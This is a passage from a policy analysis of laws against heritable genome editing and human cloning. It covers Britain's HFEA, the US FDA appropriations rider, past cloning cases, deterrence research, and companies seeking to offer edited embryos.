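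The HFEA's main complaint is that it cannot impose fines, which it describes as a gap in the middle of its range of sanctions. It argues that suspending a licence may force a clinic to close and leave patients stranded partway through treatment, while a fine would punish the clinic with little effect on patients.

This argument is sound, although it slightly overstates the gap, because the Act already allows the HFEA to add or change licence conditions. A regulator with only a drastic punishment will hesitate to use it, and clinics will realise this. A smaller penalty that the HFEA imposed more often could deter better. Fines would matter less for edited births, since a clinic that took part in one would face closure anyway and its staff would face prison. They might still help indirectly, by making clinics take record-keeping more seriously.

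The HFEA also has no authority over fertility companies that work only online. Some of these firms arrange consultations and tests, and send patients to licensed clinics for egg collection and embryo transfer. When one of them, Apricity, closed suddenly in December 2024, the HFEA could do nothing for its patients because the firm held no licence. This gap does not weaken the ban much, because the steps needed for an edited pregnancy still take place in licensed clinics, but the regulator sees less of how patients reach a clinic and what a company has promised them.

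The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (November 2023) made 15 proposals for changing the Act, covering patient safety, consent, donor information and future scientific developments. The HFEA wanted broader enforcement powers, including fines, and more freedom to concentrate on badly run clinics instead of treating all clinics alike.

That last idea would weaken the rule on visits every two years. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A Briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) consultation*, written by opponents of much embryo research, listed it among the proposals it considered extreme. The HFEA's position is reasonable for everyday safety, since a clinic with a spotless record needs fewer visits than one that keeps losing embryos. It is less convincing for the ban on edited births, because the laboratories most likely to have the skill to edit an embryo are excellent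 ones with good records. Inspectors guided by risk scores based on past mistakes would go elsewhere.

The government has been slow to respond. In July 2025 the health minister Karin Smyth said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Fertility* (2025), that the government was considering the HFEA's priorities for change. Eleven months later, in the Lords debate, Baroness Blake said for the government that the legislative programme was too full for reform in the current session. She promised to consider the options, including fines and a parliamentary committee on the subject. Deech, who had asked for a draft bill, called the reply disappointing and warned that the work would take years once it began.

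## How does the United States block edited embryos without a criminal ban?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must treat an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo as if it had never been received, whereas Britain's HFEA has to read an application before it can refuse it. The American rule comes from a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a yearly spending law and that lapses unless Congress renews it. The rider creates no crime, but it blocks such pregnancies because an older law, written for medicines, already forbids testing an unapproved product on people without going through the FDA.

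### The ordinary route to a first trial

Federal law forbids companies to send a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved it. Biological products, including vaccines and gene therapies, need a similar licence. Companies must test a product on people to win approval, so they can get an exemption for research. To get it, a company files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which sets out the animal results, the manufacturing method, the trial plan and the doctors' qualifications. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

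Under section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a trial does not need the FDA's explicit approval. It may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency stops it with an order called a clinical hold. Reviewers can order a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. Japan's new notification system works similarly, with a 60-day wait.

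Once a trial has started, the company running it must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA, usually within 15 days, and the agency can halt the trial at any time. For some gene therapies, the FDA also recommends following patients for up to 15 years.

Research that never involves a patient does not require an IND. A privately funded laboratory can therefore edit human embryos and destroy them without the FDA's permission, and companies that hope to offer edited pregnancies, such as Origin Genomics in New York, can do their early work lawfully.

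### The rider's two sentences

The rider is section 734 of the agriculture and FDA part of *Public Law 119-37*, which President Trump signed on 12 November 2025. It forbids the FDA to use money from the Act to "notify a sponsor or otherwise acknowledge receipt of a submission" for research that uses a human embryo "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". The sponsor is the company or scientist who applies. Any submission for such research "shall be deemed to have not been received by the Secretary" (the health secretary, who oversees the FDA), and the exemption that allows a trial "may not go into effect".

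Without the second sentence, the first could have allowed the trials it was meant to block. Suppose a company files an IND for an edited pregnancy on 1 March. To stop the trial, the FDA has to send the company a clinical hold, but the first sentence forbids it to spend money on notifying the company. On 31 March the company could argue that 30 days had passed without an objection and that it was free to begin. The 30 days run from the day the agency receives the application, so the second sentence prevents this by treating the application as never received.

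The word "intentionally" in the rider excludes accidents, such as a somatic gene therapy reaching a patient's sperm. The word "created" extends the rider to embryos made from edited eggs or sperm, which China's Article 336-1 may not cover. The FDA also reads the rider as covering mitochondrial donation, which Britain and Australia allow under licence.

It is less clear whether the rider covers cloning. A cloned embryo copies an existing genome, so it is hard to say that anyone has modified it, although its mitochondria usually come from another woman's egg. If the rider does not apply, the FDA would receive an application for a cloned pregnancy as usual and would have to order a hold within 30 days to block it.

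### What happens to someone who goes ahead anyway

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes using edited embryos to create babies as illegal in the United States. That is right in effect, but the offence is using an unapproved product on a patient without an investigational new drug application (IND), the same offence a clinic commits when it sells an untested stem cell injection.

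The penalties are the same as for other drug offences. A first violation of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act carries up to one year in prison and a fine. The maximum is three years for repeat offenders and for anyone who intended to defraud or mislead, which might include a scientist who hid the work from the FDA. Supplying a biological product without a licence also carries up to a year in prison. The FDA can ask a court to seize a product or order someone to stop, and a state medical board can revoke a doctor's licence.

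These sentences are shorter than Canada's ten years or Australia's fifteen, but the one-year offence is easier to prove. A prosecutor does not have to show that the accused knew they were breaking the law, or even that they knew the product was unapproved. The Supreme Court has upheld convictions of company managers who took no part in a violation but had the authority to prevent it. The owner of a clinic that transferred an edited embryo could be guilty on the same principle, whereas Canada's Act applies only to people who act "knowingly".

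A defendant would probably argue that an embryo is neither a drug nor a biological product, and no court has decided the point. The Act's definition of a drug includes articles intended to treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's structure or functions. Gene-editing molecules that correct a disease gene seem to fit that definition, but a cloned embryo fits less well, because someone might transfer it simply to have a child. In 2014 and 2024, federal appeals courts sided with the FDA against clinics that claimed stem cells taken from their own patients were not drugs. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which makes the FDA's untested claim of authority over embryos less secure.

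Detection is a bigger problem. No federal authority licenses fertility clinics. Clinics must report their success rates to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the main consequence of not reporting is being listed as a non-reporter. FDA inspectors visit clinics that handle donated eggs and sperm to check that they screen donors for infections. Like Canadian inspectors, they would find evidence of editing only by chance.

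### Eleven years of renewals

In April 2015 a team in China published the first report of editing human embryos. The embryos could not have developed into children, but the news alarmed politicians in Washington, and Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee wrote the rider. Congress passed it that December, without a separate vote, as part of a law that funded almost the whole federal government.

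The only serious attempt to drop the rider came in 2019, shortly after Democrats won control of the House. In May, a subcommittee produced a spending bill without it. Some of the rider's critics wanted to let American doctors test mitochondrial donation. But He Jiankui had made his announcement only six months earlier, and dropping the rider looked like permitting edited babies. The full committee, which Democrats also controlled, restored it in June.

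Congress has otherwise renewed the rider with little debate. For fiscal 2025, it carried the previous year's conditions forward in a full-year stopgap law instead of writing a new agriculture bill.

That spending law expired on 30 September 2025, and the next one was enacted on 12 November, after a government shutdown. In between, the FDA had no spending law and so arguably no rider. An IND takes effect after 30 days, so a company that filed on 1 October could have claimed that its trial was lawful by the end of the month. There is no sign that anyone tried. The FDA keeps some staff working during a shutdown and could have ordered a hold on safety grounds. Congress also backdated the new law to 1 October, although a court might have had to decide whether that could cancel an IND already in effect.

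### What has been in force since 1 October 2026

Section 734 of Public Law 119-37 covered the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. The House passed its agriculture and FDA bill for the following year, H.R. 8646, on 4 June. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress contains the same rider, with the same section number and wording.

*Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a law firm's note on the bill (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), suggested that section 734 might be a step towards tighter restrictions. The wording was more than ten years old by then, so it is poor evidence of a new direction. The note's more useful remark is that this kind of research may not typically involve an IND. No laboratory research does, which is why the rider has so little effect on embryo research.

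H.R. 8646 had not become law when the new fiscal year began, and the government was running on another stopgap funding law. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September and that it lasts until 11 December 2026, unless Congress passes full-year funding first. Stopgap laws normally continue spending "under the authority and conditions provided in" the previous year's Acts. Congress used this phrase in Public Law 119-37, and in another section of that law treated a clause from the 2024 agriculture law as still in effect because an earlier stopgap had continued it as a condition. The rider is the same sort of condition, so if the September stopgap uses the standard phrase, the rider has applied without a break since 1 October.

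Votes on such laws show almost nothing about what members of Congress think of editing. The September stopgap passed the House 370 to 48 and the Senate 90 to 6, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New Deadline* (2026), but its supporters were voting to keep the government open.

The next deadline is 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own agriculture bill in November, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel Issues $173B FY27 Military Construction-VA Bill* (2026). The two chambers could therefore still agree on a full-year law. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another stopgap as possible, perhaps into January or March, and does not rule out a partial shutdown.

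If the decision were delayed into the new year, a different Congress would make it. Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. In 2019 a Democratic subcommittee dropped the rider and a Democratic committee restored it, so the change of control makes another debate more likely, but its outcome is uncertain.

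If the rider lapsed, sponsors would still need an IND to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The FDA would have good grounds to order a hold, because embryo studies have found chromosomal damage and off-target changes.

### How the FDA has used its authority

The FDA first claimed this authority over cloning. Months after Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, the physicist Richard Seed said he would open a cloning clinic. In 1998 the agency wrote to the ethics boards of research institutions that anyone who wanted to create a human being by cloning needed its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The agency was applying its existing powers over drugs and biological products, so it needed no new legislation.

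The FDA followed up the letter by investigating Clonaid, a company that the Raelian movement set up to clone people. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, part of a report that argues for banning all human cloning, overlooks this and describes the letter as having led to no follow-up action. In 2001 Clonaid had a small laboratory in West Virginia, paid for by a lawyer who hoped to clone his dead baby son. FDA investigators visited it that spring. The people behind the project agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States, and the lawyer withdrew his support. Late in 2002 Clonaid falsely claimed that a cloned baby had been born abroad.

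The Clonaid case shows that the agency can act before a pregnancy, but it was an easy case because the company gave interviews about its plans and the laboratory was far from able to clone anyone.

A less famous intervention that summer probably had more practical effect. Some fertility clinics had been injecting material from a donor's egg into a patient's egg to improve her chance of pregnancy, and a few of the resulting children carried mitochondrial DNA from both women. In July 2001 the FDA wrote to clinics that such techniques required an IND. The letter was enough to make American clinics stop offering them, since the people involved were established doctors with reputations and licences to protect.

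The agency's letter to John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, had less effect. Zhang treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease caused in their case by faulty mitochondrial DNA. In New York, his team moved the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg and fertilised that egg. They then took the embryo to Mexico for transfer, and a boy was born in April 2016.

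Zhang later asked the FDA for a meeting to discuss a clinical trial, and the agency declined because of the rider. His company kept advertising the technique. In August 2017 the FDA wrote to him that he had made and exported the embryo without an IND or a licence, and that he could not lawfully use the technique on patients in the United States. The agency also objected to the advertising, but nobody prosecuted him.

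The rider did not cause Zhang's trip to Mexico. The pregnancy began in 2015, before Congress passed the rider, and Zhang would have needed an IND under the older rules but had not asked for one. The rider directly caused the agency's later refusal to meet him, though, at a time when the agency had good reason to want his data.

The FDA learned about Clonaid and Zhang because both sought publicity, so neither case is evidence of whether the agency would discover a clinic that kept quiet.

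### Why Congress never banned cloning

Few members of Congress have ever defended the birth of cloned children, and bills against it began to appear within days of the news about Dolly. None became law, because the two parties disagreed over cloned embryos that nobody would transfer. The New Atlantis traces the bills:

| Bill | What it would have forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ehlers, 1997 | Using a body cell to produce a human clone; civil penalty of up to $5,000 | No vote |
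| Feinstein, 1998 | Placing a cloned embryo in a uterus, for ten years; fine of $1 million | No vote |
| Weldon, 2001 and 2003 | Creating any cloned human embryo | Passed the House both times; no vote in the Senate |
| DeGette, 2007 | Placing a cloned embryo in a uterus | Lost in the House, 204 to 213 |
| Harris, 2013 | Creating any cloned human embryo | Did not become law |

Most Republicans wanted to ban creating cloned embryos, while most Democrats wanted to ban only transferring them to a uterus, so that scientists could take stem cells from them. The House passed Weldon's bill in 2001 by 265 votes to 162, with 63 Democrats voting for it and 19 Republicans against.

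Each side preferred having no law to having the other side's law. People who believe that a cloned embryo is a human being opposed a ban only on transferring cloned embryos to a uterus, because anyone who made such an embryo would have to destroy it or keep it frozen forever. In 2002 the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender objected that such a law would mandate the destruction of a class of human beings. Supporters of stem cell research feared that a total ban would end a promising field of medicine to prevent births that scientists could not yet achieve. The same dispute ended negotiations for a United Nations treaty.

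In 2001 Brian Kerns, a Republican from Indiana, proposed a compromise that would have banned cloning only by someone who intended to place the result in a uterus. Laboratories could have either destroyed their embryos or kept them. But prosecutors would have had to prove what a scientist planned to do with an embryo still in the dish, and research cloning would have stayed legal despite the objections of its opponents.

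The rider avoided this problem partly because it is so narrow. It does not allow or forbid laboratory editing, so neither side had to concede anything about the status of embryos. It was also part of a bill that Congress had to pass to fund the whole government, so anyone who wanted to remove it had to fight over a few lines in that bill. Feinstein's and Weldon's supporters, by contrast, each had to win a majority for a separate bill.

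Congress has not agreed on a cloning ban, but it probably has the power to pass one. Unlike Canada's Parliament, it has no general authority over crime, so it usually relies on its power to regulate commerce between the states. The New Atlantis argues that this power would be enough, since a cloning clinic would have paying clients and buy equipment from other states. It notes that a federal appeals court upheld a law protecting access to abortion clinics on similar grounds.

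### State laws and federal money

Some states have gone further than Congress. In the mid-2010s, The New Atlantis counted seven that banned all human cloning, including Arizona, Michigan and Virginia, and ten more that banned only cloning to produce children, including California and Massachusetts. More than half the states had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. The count is old, but it shows that each position in the congressional disagreement prevailed in some states.

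Some state laws add criminal penalties. Michigan's carries up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as Canada's. But a scientist could avoid it by moving to a state without a ban, and would then face only the FDA.

These laws were mostly written for cloning and barely cover editing. Older statutes on embryo research might apply to editing by accident. A 1973 Minnesota law makes it a gross misdemeanour to experiment on "a living human conceptus" except to protect its life or health. This seems to forbid editing an embryo for study, but a scientist who corrected a disease gene before a pregnancy could claim to be protecting the embryo's health. According to The New Atlantis, researchers in the state do not think the law stops them even from destroying embryos, so it probably deters nobody.

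The federal government also refuses to pay for much of this work. In December 1994 President Clinton barred federal funding for creating embryos specifically for research. Congress went further a year later with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which forbids using federal health research money to create human embryos for research or to destroy human embryos in research. The amendment also covers cloned embryos. Like the FDA rider, it is a condition in a yearly spending law, and Congress has renewed it ever since.

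The funding ban does not stop companies, charities or states from paying for the research with their own money. In 2004, California set aside $3 billion for stem cell research, including research on cloned embryos. Missouri's legislature, by contrast, has regularly included language against paying for human cloning in its spending bills since 2007.

Withholding federal money from embryo research weakens oversight as a side effect, because the most sensitive American embryo work escapes most of the supervision that comes with a federal grant. In Canada, by contrast, scientists who take public research money must also accept the national ethics policy.

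### For and against the rider

The best argument for the rider is that FDA review leaves out ethical and social questions. Reviewers judge whether a trial is safe enough to begin and, later, whether a product works. The law does not direct them to consider whether parents should be able to choose their descendants' genes, or how a market in edited embryos would affect disabled people. If a company produced excellent results in monkeys, the FDA might have no legal ground for a hold, and the first edited American pregnancy could become lawful because 30 days had passed without one. Under the rider, Congress has to decide first. Britain reaches the same result through the permitted-embryo rule, which Parliament wrote and the HFEA cannot waive.

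The rider is also cheap to enforce because it needs no inspectors or trials. It probably discourages investors and hospitals from backing a treatment that has no legal route to patients.

The main objection to the rider is that a regulator that cannot accept applications cannot set conditions or learn from the results. In Britain, the HFEA approves mitochondrial donation patient by patient and licenses the clinic that performs it. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births and were following the children's health. The FDA has no comparable process. Before Congress passed the rider, the FDA had asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, whether trials of mitochondrial donation could be ethical. In February 2016 their committee said yes, under strict conditions that included starting with male embryos, because men do not normally pass on their mitochondria.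 The rider was then less than two months old, and it prevented the FDA from acting on the advice.

This objection is strong for mitochondrial donation and weaker for editing the nuclear genome. Congress does not currently want edited pregnancies under any conditions, so the power to set conditions would have no immediate use. But reviewers need years to learn, and if Congress ever considers or allows a trial, it will want advice from people who have seen companies' unpublished data on failed edits.

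The rider does not stop FDA scientists from reading published studies or holding public meetings on embryo editing, so its text is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. But the agency loses its confidential exchanges with companies, in which companies learn what evidence the FDA wants and the FDA learns what went wrong in their laboratories.

Congress could restore that exchange without allowing any pregnancies. The rider's first sentence, which forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application, adds little protection because the second already keeps the 30 days from starting and the trial from going ahead. A revised rider could let the FDA receive and discuss applications but still prevent any from going into effect. Supporters of the present wording could reasonably reply that companies would spend money to meet whatever standards the FDA described and then press Congress to let them proceed.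 People who think heritable editing should stay forbidden even if it becomes safe would see that as a danger, while others could see it as a benefit.

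## Do the bans stop people, or send them elsewhere?

Only three people are known to have been born from edited embryos, all of them in He Jiankui's experiment in China. Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned person. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reported in 2007 that no one had substantiated a claim that a cloned human embryo had reached even the foetal stage, and no good evidence has appeared since.

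In December 2002 the Raelian company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve and promised that independent experts would test her DNA, but the test never took place. In 2009 Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist based in Kentucky, told the British newspaper *The Independent* that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a successful pregnancy. Nobody has confirmed his account. The newspaper reported that he had worked in a secret laboratory, probably in the Middle East, where no ban applied. If his account is true, a cloning ban led him to work abroad but didn't stop him.

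The count could be too low. A scientist who wants fame or customers has to reveal what they did, but a couple who only want a healthy child have good reason to keep quiet, and the edit wouldn't be visible in the child.

### Why so few people have tried

The laws may partly explain these low numbers, but most scientists also disapprove of both practices, few patients need them, and cloning is very hard.

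In January 2018 a team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai reported in the journal *Cell* that it had cloned macaque monkeys by nuclear transfer. The team transferred 79 embryos made with cells from a monkey foetus to 21 surrogate mothers. Six became pregnant, and two healthy monkeys were born. It also transferred 181 embryos made with cells from adult monkeys to 42 surrogates. Twenty-two became pregnant, but only two infants were born alive, and both soon died.

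Cloning an existing adult requires adult cells, and the study produced no surviving infant from those. Even its better result took about 40 embryos and ten surrogates for each healthy birth. An egg collection yields perhaps 10 to 20 eggs, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), so making 79 human embryos would take at least four to eight donors, and probably more because some eggs fail. Another 21 women would have to agree to pregnancies that would probably end in miscarriage. The project would be hard to keep secret with more than two dozen women involved, some of them seriously ill.

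Technical difficulty explains the absence of cloned people fairly well, even without the bans. Most countries had no cloning ban when Dolly's birth became public in 1997, and no cloned child appeared in the years before they passed one. Cloning is getting easier, though. In 2024 researchers in Shanghai reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years.

Editing, unlike cloning, can produce births at about the rate of an ordinary fertility clinic: two of the seven couples who went through with He's trial had children. The hard part is making the intended change in every cell and no other change anywhere. If a scientist fails at this, the child suffers. Technical difficulty therefore restrains people who care about the child, or who fear a scandal if the child is sick, much more than it restrains reckless people.

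### What the 2026 experiments changed

The two base-editing experiments of 2026, which Hunt described, made that hard part somewhat easier. Niakan's team used the method on donated embryos to study the gene NANOG, which they found helps establish the first cells of the future foetus and placenta. *Nature* published the study on 25 June. Egli's team edited newly fertilised eggs at PCSK9, a gene that regulates cholesterol, and at HBG, which encodes the foetal form of haemoglobin. He chose these genes because researchers had already studied both as targets for treating patients' body cells. Neither team started a pregnancy.

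Base editing did less damage to the chromosomes than the older method, and Niakan pointed out that it can change a single pair of letters in a genome of about 3 billion pairs.

Mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit, is still a serious obstacle, partly because a good result from the few cells a clinic can test before transfer is weak evidence about the rest. Off-target changes are also dangerous, since one made in a fertilised egg may reach every cell of the child and then the child's own children. Egli compared the work to a long stairway on which scientists had started "at the very bottom" and climbed a few steps.

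Even so, some scientists have changed their minds. Amander Clark, who directs a reproductive science centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought gene editing in human embryos was a non-starter. She now thinks it might one day be useful in fertility treatment.

Alexis Komor, a chemist who helped develop base editing, was more alarmed. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, she thought Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers. Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo screening, also supported the work. Komor's worry is reasonable, because an unwritten agreement carries no penalty and depends on researchers trusting each other to keep it. But Egli's experiment was lawful, and similar laboratory research had been under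 way since 2015, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone is about to attempt a birth from an edited embryo.

### Norms that say "not yet"

Professional disapproval probably restrains editing more than technical difficulty does. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that after He Jiankui's announcement, scientists including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. In 2025, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

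The case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, suggests that disapproval can stop a scientist who is willing to ask for approval, even where the law is unclear. In 2019 he said he wanted to edit embryos for couples who would otherwise pass on a form of deafness. Russia had no explicit ban on edited births. Unlike He Jiankui, Rebrikov was willing to ask for official approval, and he said he would not go ahead without it. The health ministry called the idea premature, and no pregnancy followed.

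The norm is also conditional. The organisers of the 2018 summit in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui defended his work, said the risks were too great for trials "at this time", but they also said scientists should define a responsible path towards them. A few months earlier the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, had concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances, according to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*. A norm that rests mainly on safety will weaken as the technique improves, so the norm and the technical difficulty are likely to stop deterring people at about the same time. The laws may then matter much more than they have so far.

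### How many couples need editing

Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it through fertility treatment with embryo testing. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, each embryo has a 1 in 2 chance of not inheriting it. The chance that every embryo carries the mutation is 12.5 per cent with three embryos and about 0.4 per cent with eight. When every embryo must inherit the disease, as when both parents have two copies of a recessive mutation, editing is the only way to have an unaffected child who is genetically related to both parents. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* quotes Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, as saying that editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction".

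The formula understates demand from couples who get few embryos or want several children. TecnoAndroid describes Ian Watts, who carries a mutation for Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, which damages the nerves. After three rounds of treatment, he and his partner had eight chromosomally normal embryos, three of them free of the mutation. They want three or four children, and many transfers fail, so editing might spare them another round.

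Demand could grow enormously if editing could make children healthier or cleverer than their parents, and some founders have this in mind. But traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and the 2026 experiments changed one site at a time, so nobody can sell this yet.

It is harder to show that the law has a separate effect. No birth of a gene-edited child is known in any of the 28 countries that Baylis and colleagues found to have no policy on heritable editing, though many of those countries lack the laboratories to attempt it. The best evidence that the bans matter is that companies have spent money on editing research but have so far stopped before the step the laws forbid.

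### Does a longer sentence deter?

The multiplication model treats a small chance of a long sentence as equal to a large chance of a short one if the chance multiplied by the length is the same. Research on ordinary crime does not support this. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found that a higher chance of being caught deters crime much more consistently than a harsher punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence. Police deter largely by their presence, because a thief who sees an officer outside a shop doesn't try to steal from it.

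Later work mostly agrees. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) concluded that crime responds to the number of police but found far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2017) found that offending in Florida fell by only about 2 per cent when young people turned 18, the age at which punishment becomes much harsher. But severity can have some effect. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) found that a Californian law threatening 25 years to life for a third serious offence cut felony arrests by 17 to 20 per cent among people who already had two.

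The finding about severity probably doesn't apply well to embryologists and geneticists. Many young offenders act on impulse and give little thought to a sentence years away. He Jiankui planned his experiment for more than two years. People who plan that carefully, and who would lose a career as well as their freedom, are likely to pay more attention to the length of a sentence.

The finding about certainty should carry over better, but police don't patrol embryo laboratories, so a Danish tax experiment is a closer comparison than street crime. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed audits of about 40,000 taxpayers. People hardly ever hid income that an employer or bank had already reported to the government, but often hid income that only they reported. An embryologist's notebook is also self-reported, so the comparison suggests that a ban will deter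 more if someone other than the scientist has to report what happens to each embryo.

Moral conviction also affects how people respond to threats. In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Paternoster and Simpson asked business students and managers whether they would commit corporate crimes described in short scenarios. People who thought an act very wrong said they would refuse whatever the penalty, while those with weaker objections responded to the risk of punishment. Most fertility doctors probably belong to the first group. Some advocates of embryo editing see it as a duty, so the law has to rely on the penalty to deter them. The study used imaginary cases, and people might act differently in real ones.

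He Jiankui's case is poor evidence about whether the threat of prison deters scientists. Bubela and colleagues argued that greater criminal sanctions were unlikely to deter rogue actors, given that he already faced a fine and a prison term. But he faced these only after the births. When he planned the experiment, the written penalty was small, no one had gone to prison for such an act, and he expected acclaim. A prison term that he thought would never apply to him could not have stopped him, however long it was. China made the act an explicit crime in 2021, so scientists there no longer have the same reason to dismiss the threat.

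Deterrence research is less reassuring for heritable genome editing than for theft. A policy that prevents nine burglaries in ten is a great success, but a ban that stops nine scientists in ten from creating edited babies still leaves a child with an altered genome, which that child's descendants may inherit.

### Going abroad

A scientist who can travel compares the penalty at home with the trouble of working elsewhere:

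effective deterrent = the smaller of (expected penalty at home) and (cost of moving + expected penalty abroad)

If a home country's ban deters as much as five years in prison, but moving to a country that enforces nothing is only as unpleasant as one year, the effective deterrent is one year. Making the move even slightly harder would strengthen that deterrent, but doubling the sentence at home would not.

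The clearest case of work moving elsewhere is that of John Zhang's New York team, which took an embryo to Mexico for transfer after mitochondrial replacement. A boy was born in April 2016. Zhang told *New Scientist* that in Mexico "there are no rules". The legal scholars Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) argued in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* that Mexican federal regulations on fertility research did forbid what the team had done. On their reading, Mexico had a suitable rule and did not enforce it, so a map of countries with bans is a poor guide to where a clinic could operate.

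The trip also left other doctors with less information. The parents declined further testing of the boy's mitochondrial DNA unless it was medically necessary, so scientists lost the chance to learn whether the faulty DNA increased as he grew. A British clinic would have had to plan for follow-up before getting a licence, though British parents can refuse it too.

Other clinics soon offered related techniques. A clinic in Kyiv reported a birth in January 2017 after using one to treat infertility, which Britain does not license it for. These cases show that patients will cross borders for a reproductive treatment forbidden at home, and that regulators there can do little once they have gone.

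Embryo editing drew similar interest. According to the health news site STAT, a fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to He within days of his announcement to ask for training in it. NPR reported in September 2026 that Charo, the law professor, feared "genome-editing tourism" would come next.

### The companies

Until recently, the people who might have gone abroad were individual scientists. According to Undark, Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had edited human embryos in Oregon, saw no sign in earlier years that anyone wanted to use the technique clinically. In 2025, several American companies announced that ambition or were reported to have it.

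Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist, launched Preventive in San Francisco in October 2025. KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* reports that it had raised almost $30 million, from investors said to include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his husband. The Center for Genetics and Society, reposting an article from MIT Technology Review, called this the largest known investment in the field. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive would not begin human trials until it had established safety, and that it was looking at places such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law allows such research. The company would judge its own safety evidence unless the host country had a competent regulator.

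Bootstrap Bio, in California, was more openly interested in enhancement. Its founders, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, had first written online about editing adults' genes to make them smarter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Jewish World Review. Denecke had said on a podcast that the company could "expand people's conception of what biotech is actually good for", NPR (2025) reported. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's summary of the Bloomberg report, investor information pointed to possible pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, because the company might avoid American regulation there. Denecke declined to comment to Bloomberg, so the evidence for this plan comes from documents and unnamed sources.

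Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025. Phoenix Tech, a Chinese news service relaying a Financial Times report, quotes Denecke saying the company had raised some money but couldn't raise more. No prosecutor or regulator had acted against it. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company with similar aims, also closed, after its founders fell out over where it should operate.

One of those founders, Cathy Tie, launched Origin Genomics in New York in March 2026. In its launch statement, the company said it would work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, and was "solely focused on research". It also plans to offer mitochondrial replacement if American law allows it. According to TecnoAndroid, its eventual goal is to bring edited embryos into fertility clinics. The focus on research is compatible with these plans, since Tie told NPR that she hopes the data will persuade Congress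 to lift the rider.

| Company | Known money | Places named | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | nearly $30 million | United Arab Emirates, among places considered | operating |
| Bootstrap Bio | some, amount undisclosed | Honduras, according to investor information | closed for lack of money |
| Manhattan Genomics | returned to investors | founders disagreed | closed |
| Origin Genomics | undisclosed | United States only | operating |

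No company has announced a pregnancy. The bans have influenced where Preventive and Bootstrap Bio considered working, and led Origin to lobby for a change in the law, but they have not yet moved the practice abroad. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told NPR he worried that Origin was going too fast and could make a mistake that would set back the field.

### Prosecuting people for what they do abroad

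A state can create an extraterritorial offence, which its courts can try even if the act happened in another country, to make it harder to escape a ban by moving abroad. Many countries already do this for people who sexually abuse children while travelling abroad.

France is the strongest example of a cloning ban that applies abroad. Its criminal code sets a maximum of 30 years in prison for trying to bring a cloned child to birth, and French courts can try citizens for crimes that serious wherever they commit them, even if the act is lawful there. A separate provision on the lesser offence of collecting cells, eggs or sperm to clone someone also applies to foreigners who usually live in France and commit the offence abroad.

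Chinese criminal law also applies to citizens abroad, but Article 7 of the code lets the authorities drop a case if the maximum sentence is three years or less. The maximum for transferring an edited embryo is three years if the circumstances are "serious". A Chinese doctor who did this in another country might therefore escape punishment, unless the court found the circumstances "especially serious".

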